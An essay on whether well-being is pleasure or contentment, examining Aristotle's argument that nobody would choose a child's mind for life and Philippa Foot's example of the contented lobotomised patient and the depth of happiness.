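# Whether human well-being is pleasure or contentment: the depth objection and the argument from childhood

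## What it means to identify well-being with pleasure or contentment

Philosophers use "well-being", "welfare" and "a person's good" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonism, one of the oldest theories of well-being, holds that it consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain. Closely related theories replace pleasure with contentment, or satisfaction with one's life. On all these views, how well a person's life goes depends entirely on how things feel or seem to that person. Aristotle disagreed because he thought nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however great a child's pleasures. The British philosopher Philippa Foot also disagreed, arguing that a contented lobotomised patient lacks a depth that human happiness can have.

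### Well-being, morality and happiness

A life can be good in ways that don't benefit the person living it. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines a student, Korva, who loves meat and is studying the moral case against factory farming, which he asks readers to assume is sound. In one future, Korva keeps eating meat, seldom thinks about it and feels good about her life. In the other, she gives up meat, enjoys her meals less, puts up with teasing, grows more distant from her friends and family and becomes somewhat less healthy. The vegetarian life is morally better but worse for Korva. Anyone who thinks she is better off as a vegetarian needs a further argument, such as Aristotle's view that virtue benefits the virtuous.

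Heathwood separates well-being from meaning and excellence in the same way. For example, a player may have to sacrifice well-being to master the trombone. The same distinction applies to the contented patient, whose life may strike us as less admirable than most without being any worse for the patient.

Theories of well-being also concern only what benefits a person in itself. A lottery win is good for the winner because of what the money brings, and if the winner loses it all in a foolish scheme, the win no longer looks like a benefit. Heathwood calls goods of this kind derivative, and calls a good basic if it benefits someone apart from its effects and accompaniments. Hedonists can agree that friends, health and knowledge make lives better, but they think these goods do so derivatively, through the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent.

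The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two uses of the word "happiness". It can name a state of mind, which psychologists study much as they study depression, or a life that goes well for the person leading it. In the second use, calling someone happy is a value judgement. People who think that a good life consists in getting what you want may say that Genghis Khan had a happy life, while people who think that evildoing impoverishes a life will deny it. "Happiness" is also a common translation of *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for the human good, and a reader who thinks his remarks about *eudaimonia* are about good moods will find many of them plainly false. The opposite mistake is to take "happiness" to mean a life that goes well when it names a state of mind. This makes hedonism look true by definition, because a happy life in the second sense is simply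 one that goes well.

### Pleasure, enjoyment, contentment and life satisfaction

Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly. It includes bodily pleasures, such as those of food, drink, sex or a warm bath, and also being pleased that something is so, for example that the morning's writing went well. They use "pain" just as broadly, to include grief. Philosophers disagree about what all pleasures have in common. Some say it is a felt quality, and others say it is an attitude, such as wanting the experience one is having. A hedonist can accept either view.

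Enjoyment is pleasure taken in something one does or undergoes, such as a swim or a conversation. Contentment is being at ease with one's condition and wanting nothing changed, whether or not one feels strong pleasure. It usually feels pleasant, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes it as mellow, in contrast to florid ecstasy. Life satisfaction is a person's favourable judgement of their life as a whole. A dog wagging its tail at a visitor is enjoying itself but never makes such a judgement.

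Pleasure, life satisfaction and contentment usually occur together, but they need not. Heathwood describes a woman with a high-powered career who judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, but who spends her days anxious, annoyed and exhausted. Her life satisfaction is high, but her balance of pleasure over pain is poor. Suppose she also loves her hour-long swim each Sunday morning, and would gladly swap her schedule for a quieter one. She then has some real enjoyment and is satisfied with her life, but she is not content.

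Surveys show something similar across populations. The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues analysed worldwide Gallup data in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness summarises their results. Household income correlated at 0.44 with how people rated their lives (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none), but only at 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. A government trying to raise "happiness" would therefore need to specify whether it meant people's ratings of their lives or their feelings.

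### The hedonist formula and its relatives

The simplest hedonism is that of Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English founder of utilitarianism. Divide a life into short stretches, numbered *i*. Let *p* be the intensity of the pleasure in a stretch, *q* the intensity of the pain, and *d* how long the stretch lasts. Lifetime well-being *W* is then:

*W* = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *d*ᵢ

An hour of pleasure at intensity 3 adds as much to well-being as three hours at intensity 1. An hour in which pleasure of 3 accompanies pain of 2 adds as much as one hour at intensity 1. This arithmetic is an idealisation, since nobody has a unit of pleasure, and multiplying intensity by duration is only the simplest way to combine them. The definition of hedonism in *The Philosophy of Well-Being* does not specify how intensity and duration determine a pleasure's value.

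Bentham's own list of things to weigh was longer and included how certain a pleasure is, how soon it will come and whether it will lead to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that those considerations only help to predict how much pleasure a person will get. For the person who gets the pleasure, only its intensity and duration count in themselves.

The sum leaves out several things that people care about. It does not depend on what a pleasure is about, and Bentham accepted that pleasure from push-pin, a parlour game, is therefore worth as much as the same amount of pleasure from poetry. The age and abilities of whoever feels the pleasure make no difference either. Nor does the order of pleasures, so a life that starts badly and improves scores the same as one with the same total that starts well and declines. Some later hedonists changed the formula, most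 famously John Stuart Mill, who gave extra weight to pleasures of higher quality.

A thoroughgoing hedonist also holds that pleasure benefits us because it is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this as separate from the claim that well-being consists only of pleasure. Someone could accept that claim but hold that pleasure is good for us because it fulfils our nature, not because it is pleasant.

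The contentment version replaces *p* − *q* with *c*, the degree to which a person is at ease and wants nothing changed:

*W* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Pleasure has no obvious ceiling, but contentment can be complete, even in a life without a single thrill, because someone who wants nothing changed cannot want change any less. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus came close to identifying well-being with contentment. He took happiness to be the complete absence of pain, above all mental pain, including the pain of wanting more than the bare necessities. People can reach such a state by getting more or by wanting less. Epicurus recommended wanting less and advised his followers to stay away from marketplaces. The entry on well-being suggests that many researchers in positive psychology (the scientific study of happiness and flourishing) now assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person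 living it is contented with it.

On the life-satisfaction version, *W* is how favourably the person judges their life as a whole, rather than a sum. This gives people an appealing authority over their own lives, but it also creates difficulties that summing avoids. In Heathwood's example, Ailsa is satisfied with her life at noon but dissatisfied with the same life at midnight because her standards have shifted, and it is hard to say which judgement counts. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) reports a related objection from Plant that, if only a person's own overall aims matter, people could make their lives go as well as possible by adopting trivially easy aims, such as having hair.

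### Four claims about pleasure

Hedonism borrows some of its plausibility from weaker claims that nearly everyone accepts. There are four to keep apart:

1. Pleasure is good for us. This could be true even if pleasure were merely useful, say because cheerful people make friends more easily.
2. Pleasure is part of our good: it benefits us in itself, whatever else it leads to.
3. Pleasure is reliable evidence of our good, so that someone who is enjoying life is probably doing well.
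4. Pleasure is the whole of our good.

Aristotle and Foot attack only the claim that pleasure is the whole of our good. Aristotle even thought the best life was also the most pleasant one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that hedonistic theories would be far less unpopular if they counted pleasure and pain as just two important things among others.

A critic of hedonism can accept that contentment is normally a sign of well-being. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness, we learn that Ned is happy and infer that he is doing well. When we find out that his wife and friends secretly hate him, we still call him happy but withdraw the inference. The critic can likewise say that the lobotomised patient's contentment is a misleading sign. A hedonist cannot say this, because hedonism identifies well-being with pleasure and so leaves nothing further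 for pleasure to be a sign of.

### Why anyone would think pleasure is the whole of it

Part of the view's appeal is that nothing seems to benefit us if we never feel it. The Happier Lives Institute asks how a thing can have affected me if I never feel its impact. Heathwood gives the example of Ira, who gets no pleasure from company and would rather hike, follow baseball and listen to music alone. In his twenties he keeps up friendships because people have told him he should. They bring him nothing else he wants, and when he lets them lapse he wonders why he waited so long. It is hard to believe that those friendships were good for him.

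Ira's case is evidence against the idea that friendship benefits people regardless of how they feel about it, but it does not establish hedonism. A person may need to like a friendship to benefit from it, and the friendship may still contribute something that the liking alone would not. Some philosophers accept that only conscious experience can benefit us but deny that pleasantness is the only thing that makes experience valuable.

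There is another way to rule out supposed benefits that never touch a person's life. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, considers his desire for people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish. Their flourishing would add nothing to his well-being. One explanation is that he will never experience it. Griffin's alternative is that it fits none of the headings on a list of what enhances a life, such as happiness, knowledge and personal relations.

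Hedonists can also argue that the goodness of pleasure is obvious to whoever is feeling it. The philosopher Roger Crisp, whose argument is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism, observes that few serious thinkers have called innocent pleasure worthless, while disagreement about other proposed goods has never stopped. The way we explain why things are good seems to support hedonism too. Money, holidays and health are often said to be good because they lead to enjoyment, but there seems to be no further answer to why enjoyment is good.

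This is good support for counting pleasure as part of our good, but much weaker support for counting it as the whole. The goodness of pleasure, however vivid, cannot show that nothing else is good, and someone who believes in several goods can say that friendship is also good because of what it is. The entry also doubts that philosophers' opinions are a fair sample. Western philosophy has been individualistic, and the people practising systematic ethics have mostly been men in societies that left the care of relationships largely to women. Such people may well have undervalued relationships.

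Finally, hedonism applies to infants and animals exactly as it applies to adults, since a baby or a dog can also be comfortable or in pain. The life-satisfaction version does not apply to them, because they cannot assess their lives, unless its defenders add a separate theory for such creatures. Most philosophers prefer to avoid that because they accept invariabilism, the view that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that can fare well or badly. Hedonism therefore has a real advantage over the life-satisfaction version, but a smaller one over theories that count pleasure as one good among several, since those theories also imply that pleasure is good for the baby.

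### The rival theories and the three cases

Four families of theory compete with hedonism over the cases at issue:

- On an objective-list view, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person in themselves, whether or not they please.
- On a perfectionist view, a person's good is the development and exercise of human capacities.
- On a hybrid view, a person's good is enjoying things that are worth enjoying, so that neither the enjoyment nor the worthwhile thing suffices alone.
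- On an own-values view, what a person wants, values or would endorse fixes that person's good.

In the first case, a happy child plays all day, delights in small things and seems to be doing as well as anyone could wish. In the second, a patient has had a lobotomy, an operation that cuts nerve connections at the front of the brain, and is now perfectly content with very little. In the third, an adult is offered a child's mind for the rest of life, with a child's pleasures guaranteed.

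If the pleasures are equally intense and last the same number of years in all three cases, the hedonist's formula gives the same result for each. Most people, however, react differently to each case. The best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's "experience machine", does not explain the difference. Nozick imagined a device that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in because we want to do things, not merely seem to do them. But the child's toys are real, and we can suppose that people really do love the patient. If something is missing from the patient's life, or from the life offered to the adult, it must be something other than contact with reality.

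## Aristotle's argument from childhood

Aristotle's remark about a child's mind is one sentence in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his best-known work on how to live. He was replying to Eudoxus, a mathematician and astronomer from Plato's circle and an early hedonist, who held that pleasure is *the* good, not merely one good among others. Aristotle's reply depends on a way of arguing that both men used.

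### Eudoxus's case for pleasure

Aristotle reports four arguments:

- All creatures, rational or not, pursue pleasure. Each creature finds what is good for it, as it finds its own food, so the thing that all of them pursue must be the good.
- All creatures shun pain for what it is in itself, so its opposite must be worth choosing for what it is in itself.
- We choose pleasure for its own sake, since nobody asks people what they are enjoying themselves *for*.
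- Adding pleasure to something good, such as a just act, makes it more worth choosing, and only the good can increase the good.

According to Aristotle, people believed Eudoxus mainly because of his character. He was remarkably self-controlled, so nobody suspected him of arguing in defense of his own appetites.

Aristotle accepts much of this. Some opponents had replied that a thing need not be good just because everything aims at it. He thinks this reply is nonsense, because what everyone believes is so, and anyone who rejects such a belief will hardly have a more credible one to offer. But he resists the step from "a good" to "the good". Any good thing is more worth having along with another good thing, so the fact that adding pleasure makes a good thing more worth having shows only that pleasure is one of the goods. Plato had already used the same point against hedonism. He argued that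 a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, and that nothing added to the good could improve it, so pleasure cannot be the good.

### The friend, the child and the things we would want anyway

One of Aristotle's examples contrasts a flatterer, who keeps us company for the sake of our pleasure, with a friend, who does so for the sake of our good. We blame the flatterer and praise the friend. If our good were simply our pleasure, both would be aiming at the same thing. The example is not decisive, since a hedonist can answer that flattery pleases us now but leaves us with less pleasure overall. Aristotle himself concludes only that either pleasure is not good or pleasures differ in kind.

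Aristotle says that nobody would want to go through life "with the intellect of a child", even if he took the greatest delight in the things that children enjoy. Nor would anyone choose to enjoy an utterly disgraceful act, even if no pain ever followed. He adds that we would care about some things, such as seeing, remembering, knowing and having the virtues, even if they brought us no pleasure. Pleasure may always accompany them, but Aristotle thinks that makes no difference, because we would choose them without it.

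Aristotle tests hedonism by separating pleasure from understanding. He considers a life with a child's pleasures but little understanding, then lists things, including understanding, that we would want even if they brought no pleasure. He concludes that pleasure is not the good and that not every pleasure is desirable, but that some pleasures are desirable in themselves.

### Earlier versions

Plato had already compared whole lives in this way. In his *Philebus*, Socrates and Protarchus, a young defender of pleasure, agree that the good must be complete, sufficient on its own, and pursued by every intelligent being. They then consider a life of pleasure without wisdom and a life of wisdom without pleasure.

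Protarchus says he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and would need nothing more. Socrates replies that without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he would not recall that he ever had, and without the power of calculation, he could not look forward to enjoying himself later. His life would be that of a mollusc or an oyster. Protarchus has no answer, but he also turns down a life of perfect knowledge without pleasure or pain, and says that everyone would prefer a mixture of pleasure and knowledge.

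Hedonists can answer Plato's example of the oyster more easily than Aristotle's example of the child. It is hard to believe that an oyster has great pleasures, and it certainly lacks those of memory and anticipation. A child, by contrast, remembers yesterday's trip to the beach, looks forward to her birthday and knows that she is having fun.

Aristotle seems to have first used the idea in the *Protrepticus*, a dialogue urging young people to take up philosophy, which he probably wrote soon after 353 BCE. The work has not survived, but D. S. Hutchinson and Monte Ransome Johnson have reconstructed parts of it from quotations by the later philosopher Iamblichus. In their 2017 edition, one speaker says that nobody would accept the greatest wealth and power if it meant going mad, even if the wildest pleasures came with it. He adds that none of us could bear to be drunk or childish until the end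 of our lives. He also says that sleep would not be worth choosing even if it came with every pleasure, because dreams are false.

The speaker concludes that nothing else benefits a person whose intelligence is ruined. The editors attribute this speech to a character, Heraclides, who takes a much gloomier view of human life than Aristotle did, so we should not assume that Aristotle agreed with all of it. When Aristotle uses the example of the child in his own voice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he concludes much less and leaves out the dreamer. Leaving out the dreamer helps the argument, because someone could refuse a lifetime of pleasant dreams just because they dislike illusion, whereas the child is awake and playing with real things.

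In Benjamin Jowett's translation of the *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would not at least want sight. A hedonist can reply that we want sight because it is useful. But in *Aristotle's Lost Protrepticus* (2009), an earlier version of Hutchinson and Johnson's reconstruction, the character who stands for Aristotle says that one would choose to have sight even if nothing came of it beyond seeing.

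### The argument step by step

Aristotle leaves some of his premises unstated. With those filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, then whichever of two lives has the greater balance of pleasure over pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. A life spent with a child's mind could have a greater balance of pleasure over pain than a good adult life.
3. So, if hedonism is true, such a childlike life would be better for the person who lives it than a good adult life.
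4. No sensible person who understood both lives would choose the childlike one.
5. If no sensible person who understood both lives would choose the childlike one, then it is not the better life for the person who lives it.
6. So the childlike life is not better for the person who lives it.
7. So hedonism is false.

The argument requires the childlike life to have more pleasure than the adult life. If the amounts were equal, a hedonist would be indifferent between the two lives and could consistently choose the adult one. Suppose instead that both lives last 80 years and that the average intensity of pleasure minus pain is 3 in the childlike life and 2 in the adult one. Bentham's formula then gives 240 for the childlike life and 160 for the adult one, so a hedonist has to say that anyone who turns down the childlike life is making a large mistake about their own interests.

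The steps are valid, but they show only that pleasure is not the whole of a person's good. Pleasure may still be part of it, as Protarchus's refusal of knowledge without pleasure suggests. The steps also don't establish what the childlike life lacks, which could be knowledge, friendship between equals, independence or something else. The argument applies only to hedonists who count just the amount of pleasure. A hedonist who ranks pleasures by quality can reject premise 1 and agree that the adult life is better.

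### Does the child really have more pleasure?

People may turn down the childlike life because they doubt it would be so pleasant. Children cry, get bored, fear the dark and depend on others for nearly everything. An adult with a child's mind would also be easy to cheat or mistreat. We can stipulate that none of this happens, but people may still have it in mind when they choose. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people can set such things aside.

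The translations differ on how much pleasure the childlike life could contain. In W. D. Ross's version, the person turns down a child's mind "however much" he would enjoy what children enjoy, which sets no limit. In F. H. Peters's translation of Book X, he would enjoy a child's pleasures "in the highest possible degree", which could imply a limit. If a child's pleasures can never average more than 3, and an adult with music, love and absorbing work can average 4, a hedonist should also refuse the childlike life, so the refusal is no evidence against hedonism. The argument therefore needs Ross's version or an explicit stipulation that the childlike life has more pleasure.

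Aristotle himself did not believe that a childlike life could be so pleasant. He thought that an activity is most pleasant when a faculty in its best condition is at work on the finest of its objects, and that philosophical thinking is the most pleasant of the virtuous activities. A child's mind is not yet in its best condition. He must therefore be granting Eudoxus more childish pleasure than he thinks possible, to show that even this would not be enough. That is a fair way to argue, but a reader who shares Aristotle's opinion of childish pleasures may refuse the childlike life partly because they expect to enjoy it less, so their refusal is weak evidence about whether anything besides pleasure matters.

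### Is the refusal only an expression of adult tastes?

The people who refuse to live with a child's mind are all adults. They like conversation, novels and getting better at their jobs, so naturally they dislike the prospect of a life without them. But with a child's mind they would not miss them. A six-year-old might refuse just as firmly to grow up if told that adults enjoy spending their days in meetings.

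Aristotle notices that boys, too, think the things they value among themselves are the best. He holds that when opinions conflict, what is truly pleasant and valuable is whatever seems so to a good person, just as we trust a healthy person over someone with a fever about whether food tastes sweet.

Comparing childhood to a fever won't persuade a hedonist, who can ask how we know that the adult is the healthy one. The comparison is also poor because childhood is a normal stage of life. A better reason to trust adults is that, unlike children, they have experienced both stages. Mill's appeal to competent judges relies on a similar difference in experience. However, few adults remember much of what it was like to be four.

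The claim that nobody would choose the childlike life also risks becoming true by definition. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics*, a companion to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that only a completely slavish person would choose to live only for the pleasures of food and sex. He adds that such a person might as well have been born a beast, and that the ox the Egyptians worshipped as Apis had more of those pleasures than many kings. Plato's Socrates similarly says that anyone who chose against the truly desirable life would do so from ignorance or some unfortunate necessity. If we dismiss everyone who would accept the childlike life as slavish or ignorant, the agreement among those who are left is no longer evidence. Premise 4 is informative only if we can tell who is sensible without asking what they would choose.

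Someone who holds an own-values view could accept without difficulty that the refusal expresses adult tastes. On that view, a childlike life would be bad for these adults precisely because it leaves out things they care about. This is still an argument against hedonism, but it does not support the idea that knowledge or understanding is good for people whatever they care about.

### Might people refuse out of duty or dignity?

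A mother may refuse to live with a child's mind because her children need her. Someone else may refuse because they find the idea undignified, whether or not it would be bad for them. Neither refusal is evidence about well-being. Heathwood's example of Korva, a student who gives up meat and is worse off for it, shows how a person can reasonably choose what is worse for them.

Aristotle's example of pleasure from a disgraceful act is especially open to this reply. Most of us would refuse to enjoy betraying a friend because betrayal is wrong, whatever it would do for our own well-being. Aristotle does not sharply separate morality from well-being, since he thinks a good life consists mainly in acting virtuously. But a hedonist does separate them, and so can set the example aside.

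The child's case is stronger because staying a child wrongs nobody. We can also remove the chooser's duties by asking what we would want for someone else. Few fathers, thinking only of what would be best for a newborn daughter, would hope that she keeps the mind of a three-year-old for eighty years, even if someone could guarantee that she would be looked after and delighted throughout. She has no dependants, so duty to them plays no part in that judgement. Concern for dignity may still play a part, because a father may be unable to separate the thought that such a life would be bad for her from the thought that it would be a lesser kind of life.

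### From what we would choose to what is good for us

Premise 5, which links choice to benefit, is the one a modern hedonist is most likely to reject. People often refuse things that would be good for them, out of habit, fear or attachment to what they already have. Even if everyone refused the childlike life, they might all be mistaken about what is good for them.

Eudoxus could not easily say this. He inferred that pleasure is the good from the fact that all creatures pursue it, so he can hardly dismiss a universal refusal. Aristotle, who also takes seriously what everyone believes, can fairly hold him to that standard. The argument therefore has most force against hedonists who rely on what people want or choose. Someone who accepts hedonism for another reason, such as that pleasure seems obviously good while they are feeling it, need not treat people's choices as evidence of what is good.

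The premise is more credible if we weaken it. If sensible people who understood both lives and were thinking only of their own good would all refuse the childlike one, that is strong evidence that it is not better for them. Hedonism might still be true, but a hedonist would have to explain why so many people get this choice wrong.

### Staying a child, returning to childhood and being a child

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle imagines a person who has a child's intellect throughout life. Because the comparison is between two complete lives, the person in the childlike life never had an adult mind and so loses nothing. Attachment to one's present work or marriage is therefore not a good reason to refuse the childlike life.

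In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that no one of good sense could bear to return to the life one lives as a child. A woman who went back to the mind of a five-year-old would no longer understand her marriage, her friends' troubles or the book she had half written. She might also doubt that the contented person who resulted would be her. Aristotle gives some support to that doubt when he says that reason, more than anything else, is what a human being is, and that it would be strange to choose the life of something other than oneself. But if she refuses because going back looks like ceasing to exist, her refusal is little evidence of how good the childlike life is for whoever lives it. Returning to childhood is therefore a more vivid case than a life spent entirely as a child, but weaker evidence against hedonism.

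In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle also uses the remark for a different purpose, when he asks what makes it better to be alive than never to have been born. He lists childhood among the parts of life that do not make it better, along with illness, extreme pain and unbroken sleep, which he thinks would be no different from living as a plant. If he means that a happy childhood would not be enough to make a life worth having, he goes too far. Few people would deny that a cheerful child who died at eight was better off for having lived. The claim in the *Nicomachean Ethics* is more modest, since it implies only that a whole life lived like a child's would fall short of what a person can have.

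In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies that a boy can be *eudaimon*, or happy in the sense of living the best human life. He thinks a boy is too young for the kind of activity that makes up that life, and that being *eudaimon* also takes a complete life. People who call a boy happy are congratulating him on their hopes for him. Aristotle also denies that any horse, bird or fish is happy, yet he says that some of these animals live better than others, according to goods of some other kind. By the same reasoning, a boy who is not yet *eudaimon* may be doing very well for a boy. The argument does not imply that actual children, who have not chosen to be children, are badly off, and what is good for them is a separate question.

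### Pleasure as the completion of an activity

In the two chapters after the remark about the child, Aristotle explains why nobody would make the trade. He argues that pleasure is like seeing, which is complete at every moment, rather than a process like building a temple, which is incomplete until the last stone is in place. Pleasure comes with an activity and completes it, as bloom comes with youth. The better the faculty and the finer its object, the more complete and pleasant the activity is. When the activity slackens, the pleasure fades, which is why we enjoy new things more than familiar ones.

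Aristotle concludes that pleasures differ in kind, as activities do. His evidence is partly psychological. People who enjoy geometry get better at it, because the pleasure that belongs to an activity strengthens it. Pleasure from another activity hinders it. Someone who loves the flute cannot follow an argument while a flute is playing nearby, and theatre audiences eat most of their sweets when the actors are bad. If all pleasures were of one kind, we might expect the flute to make the argument more enjoyable. A hedonist can reply that two activities compete for limited attention even if their pleasures are alike.

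More importantly, Aristotle thinks a pleasure is good if it belongs to a worthy activity and bad if it belongs to an unworthy one. We also cannot have the pleasure without the activity, so only a just person can have a just person's pleasure, and only a musical person can have a musician's. A child's delight in building a sandcastle completes that activity, and making the delight more intense would not turn it into the pleasure of understanding why the tide comes in. Someone who keeps a child's mind for life therefore misses both adult activities and their pleasures, and no quantity of other pleasures makes up for this. Aristotle accepts play as rest that prepares us for serious activity, but he thinks it would be absurd to work and suffer all one's life for the sake of amusement.

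One might try to add this to Bentham's formula by giving each stretch of life a weight *v* for the worth of the activity:

*W* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *d*ᵢ

With a high enough weight for adult activities, the formula ranks the adult life above the childlike one. But it still misrepresents Aristotle. An hour of seeing or understanding that brought neither pleasure nor pain would score zero whatever its weight, yet he says we would choose to see and understand anyway. For him, the value lies in the activity, and the pleasure is good because of the activity it completes.

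Aristotle therefore needs a way of ranking activities that does not depend on how pleasant they are, and he bases it on his view of human nature. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, so he takes the distinctive human activity to be the use of reason and concludes that the human good is to reason well. A hedonist can accept that reason is distinctive of human beings but deny that using it benefits them unless they enjoy it.

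Aristotle's account also makes his own thought experiment harder to imagine. He thinks life and pleasure are inseparable, because there is no pleasure without activity and pleasure completes every activity. He therefore declines to say whether we want to live because living is pleasant or want pleasure because it completes our lives. If he is right, an adult who took on a child's mind would also have different pleasures, and it would then be unclear what it means for the childlike life to contain more pleasure.

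## Philippa Foot on the lobotomised patient and the depth of happiness

Aristotle ranked activities by asking what is distinctive of human beings. Philippa Foot (1920–2010) revived that approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001), her only monograph. Its sixth chapter, "Happiness and Human Good", contains the example of the lobotomised patient. There she also agrees with Aristotle that we would not want a child's pleasures "at the cost of remaining a child". She wrote the chapter mainly because common ideas about happiness seemed to undermine her theory of virtue, and refuting hedonism was secondary.

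### Natural goodness and the threat from happiness

Foot's theory starts from how we judge plants and animals. Owls hunt at night, so an owl that cannot see in the dark has something wrong with it, whatever anyone feels about owls. Such judgements compare an individual with how its species lives, which need not be what is most common. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot gives the example that human beings have 32 teeth, although very few people do. Not every oddity is a defect. A peacock needs its colourful tail to win a mate, but a blue tit without its blue patch is merely unusual. Foot calls this kind of goodness "natural goodness" and thinks moral goodness is a case of it. People need courage, justice and temperance to live as human beings do, much as owls need night vision. She calls vice "a form of natural defect" in *Philippa Foot*, an interview with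 Lewis.

Foot doesn't mean that the virtues help us survive and have children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, she counted infertility as a defect but saw nothing defective in choosing to remain childless, because the human good differs from that of a plant or an animal.

Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, finds two arguments in the chapter that Foot had to answer. Both begin with the claim that happiness is the human good. The first is that it is therefore rational to pursue happiness, and since wickedness is sometimes the best way to get it, it is sometimes rational to do what virtue forbids. Foot had argued in the earlier chapters that this is never rational. The second is that if virtues are the traits human beings need for their good, and their good is happiness, then virtue should never require anyone to give up happiness. But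 people sometimes do give up their happiness in order to act well.

Both arguments are hard to resist if happiness is a state of mind that a person could have regardless of what they were doing. Foot therefore looks for ways happiness depends on what a person is happy about.

### The patient who picks up leaves

Foot recalls hearing a doctor describe a patient, who had perhaps had a prefrontal lobotomy, as happy all day long picking up leaves. It struck her that most of us are not happy all day long doing what we do. Yet she thought it would be very strange for even the kindest father to arrange the same operation for his normal child.

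Suppose that a year of complete contentment counts as 1 and that an ordinary adult averages 0.6. On the contentment version of Bentham's formula, the patient would score 40 for forty years of picking up leaves, while the ordinary adult would score 24 over the same period. If well-being were contentment, a kind father should at least be tempted by the operation for his child, but he isn't.

A kind father isn't thinking of his own pride or convenience, but he may still have reasons to refuse the operation that don't concern how well off contented people are. It would mean cutting into a healthy brain, and he might refuse because it could go wrong or because he thinks nobody has the right to do that to a child. To remove these reasons, suppose instead that a virus is about to have the same painless effect on a healthy girl, and her father has a safe cure. Few loving fathers would withhold it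 because she would be more contented without it.

The alternative to the operation matters too. A father whose daughter lived in constant terror might well choose a life of picking up leaves for her, and families of real patients faced choices somewhat like this. Foot's example is about a normal child, so it supports the claim that contentment doesn't justify every sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the patient has a bad life.

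Foot had already discussed when life is a good to the person living it in her essay "Euthanasia" (1977). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denies that the value of a life is its balance of pleasure over pain. A life full of suffering may still be good for the person who has it, and merely existing without suffering is not a good in itself. On her view, a life's value depends on its being recognisably human and having a minimum of basic goods, such as enough food, rest at night, the support of a family or community, and hopes for the future. The leaf-picker may be well fed, well rested and surrounded by people who look after him, but it is less clear that he hopes for anything. By Foot's standards, his life could be worth living and still fall far short of what his father would have wanted for him.

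### Happiness and what it is about

Foot calls happiness a "protean" concept because it appears in many forms. Someone can be happy gardening, be in a happy frame of mind or have a happy life, and contentment is different from enjoyment or joy. She thinks we go wrong when we treat all of these as inner states that could have had any cause, like a headache or a tune in one's head. We can identify a headache without knowing whether wine or a stuffy room caused it.

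Foot argues that deep happiness cannot be separated from its objects in this way. It is about "things that are basic in human life", such as home, family, work and friendship. People from very different cultures can understand someone's deep happiness over a birth, or deep grief over the death of a parent, a child or a friend. On her account, happiness is deep because of what it is about. Other philosophers instead explain depth by how a feeling affects the rest of a person's mind.

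Foot borrows a term from Ludwig Wittgenstein and calls the connection "grammatical". She means that the connection is part of the concept of deep happiness, so we don't discover it by observing what causes the feeling. Her early paper "Moral Beliefs" (1959) makes a similar claim about pride. A man cannot stay proud of his prize pumpkin once he learns that someone else's pumpkin won. Nor can anyone be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke, which may make it a real achievement.

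The same seems true of picking up leaves. If a man told us he was deeply happy because he had picked up a leaf, we would ask why this mattered to him. Perhaps he had been paralysed for a year, or perhaps the leaf came from a tree that his late wife planted. Without such a background, we would accept that he was cheerful but would not understand the claim that his happiness was deep.

However, gardeners also pick up leaves, and Foot gives gardening as an example of something people are happy doing. So the task itself can't be what makes the patient's happiness shallow. A gardener clearing a lawn knows why it needs clearing, remembers how it looked in summer and may be doing it for a neighbour. The patient may understand none of this. If so, his happiness is shallow at least as much because of his limited understanding as because of the task.

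Wittgenstein's case is almost the reverse of the patient's. He was often tormented, yet his dying message to his friends was that he had had a wonderful life. This is surprising if a wonderful life must be a contented one, but Foot thinks the message rings true because of what he had done, above all in philosophy. However, a life can be wonderful in what it achieves without being good for the person living it, so his case is weaker evidence about well-being than the father's refusal.

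Foot's claim about concepts has a similar limitation. Even if she is right that nobody can be deeply happy about something they think trivial, it does not follow that deep happiness is better for a person than an equal amount of shallow happiness. The example of the kind father does connect depth with well-being, because he is choosing only for his child's sake.

### Why a young child's happiness is not deep

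Foot says it is impossible to attribute an adult's deep happiness to a young child. A toddler can be excited, elated or contented, and can enjoy a bath as much as an adult can. But someone can be deeply happy that her brother has come home safely from a war only if she knows what a war is and what might have happened to him. A toddler doesn't know these things, so she can't be glad that her uncle is alive, even if she enjoys being picked up by him.

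This fits Aristotle's view that nobody can have a musician's pleasure without being musical. But Foot's version depends less on ranking activities, because she needs to claim only that some happiness requires beliefs a young child doesn't have, not that thinking is finer than playing.

Foot's list of basic things creates a difficulty. Home, family and friendship matter at least as much to a four-year-old as to her parents. If happiness were deep whenever it was about one of these, the child's happiness at her mother's return from hospital would be as deep as anyone's. Foot could reply that the child doesn't yet understand what a mother is to her, or that people die. This reply works well for babies but much less well for children of seven or eight, who understand quite a lot and can grieve terribly. On this account, a child's happiness would gradually gain depth as she grows.

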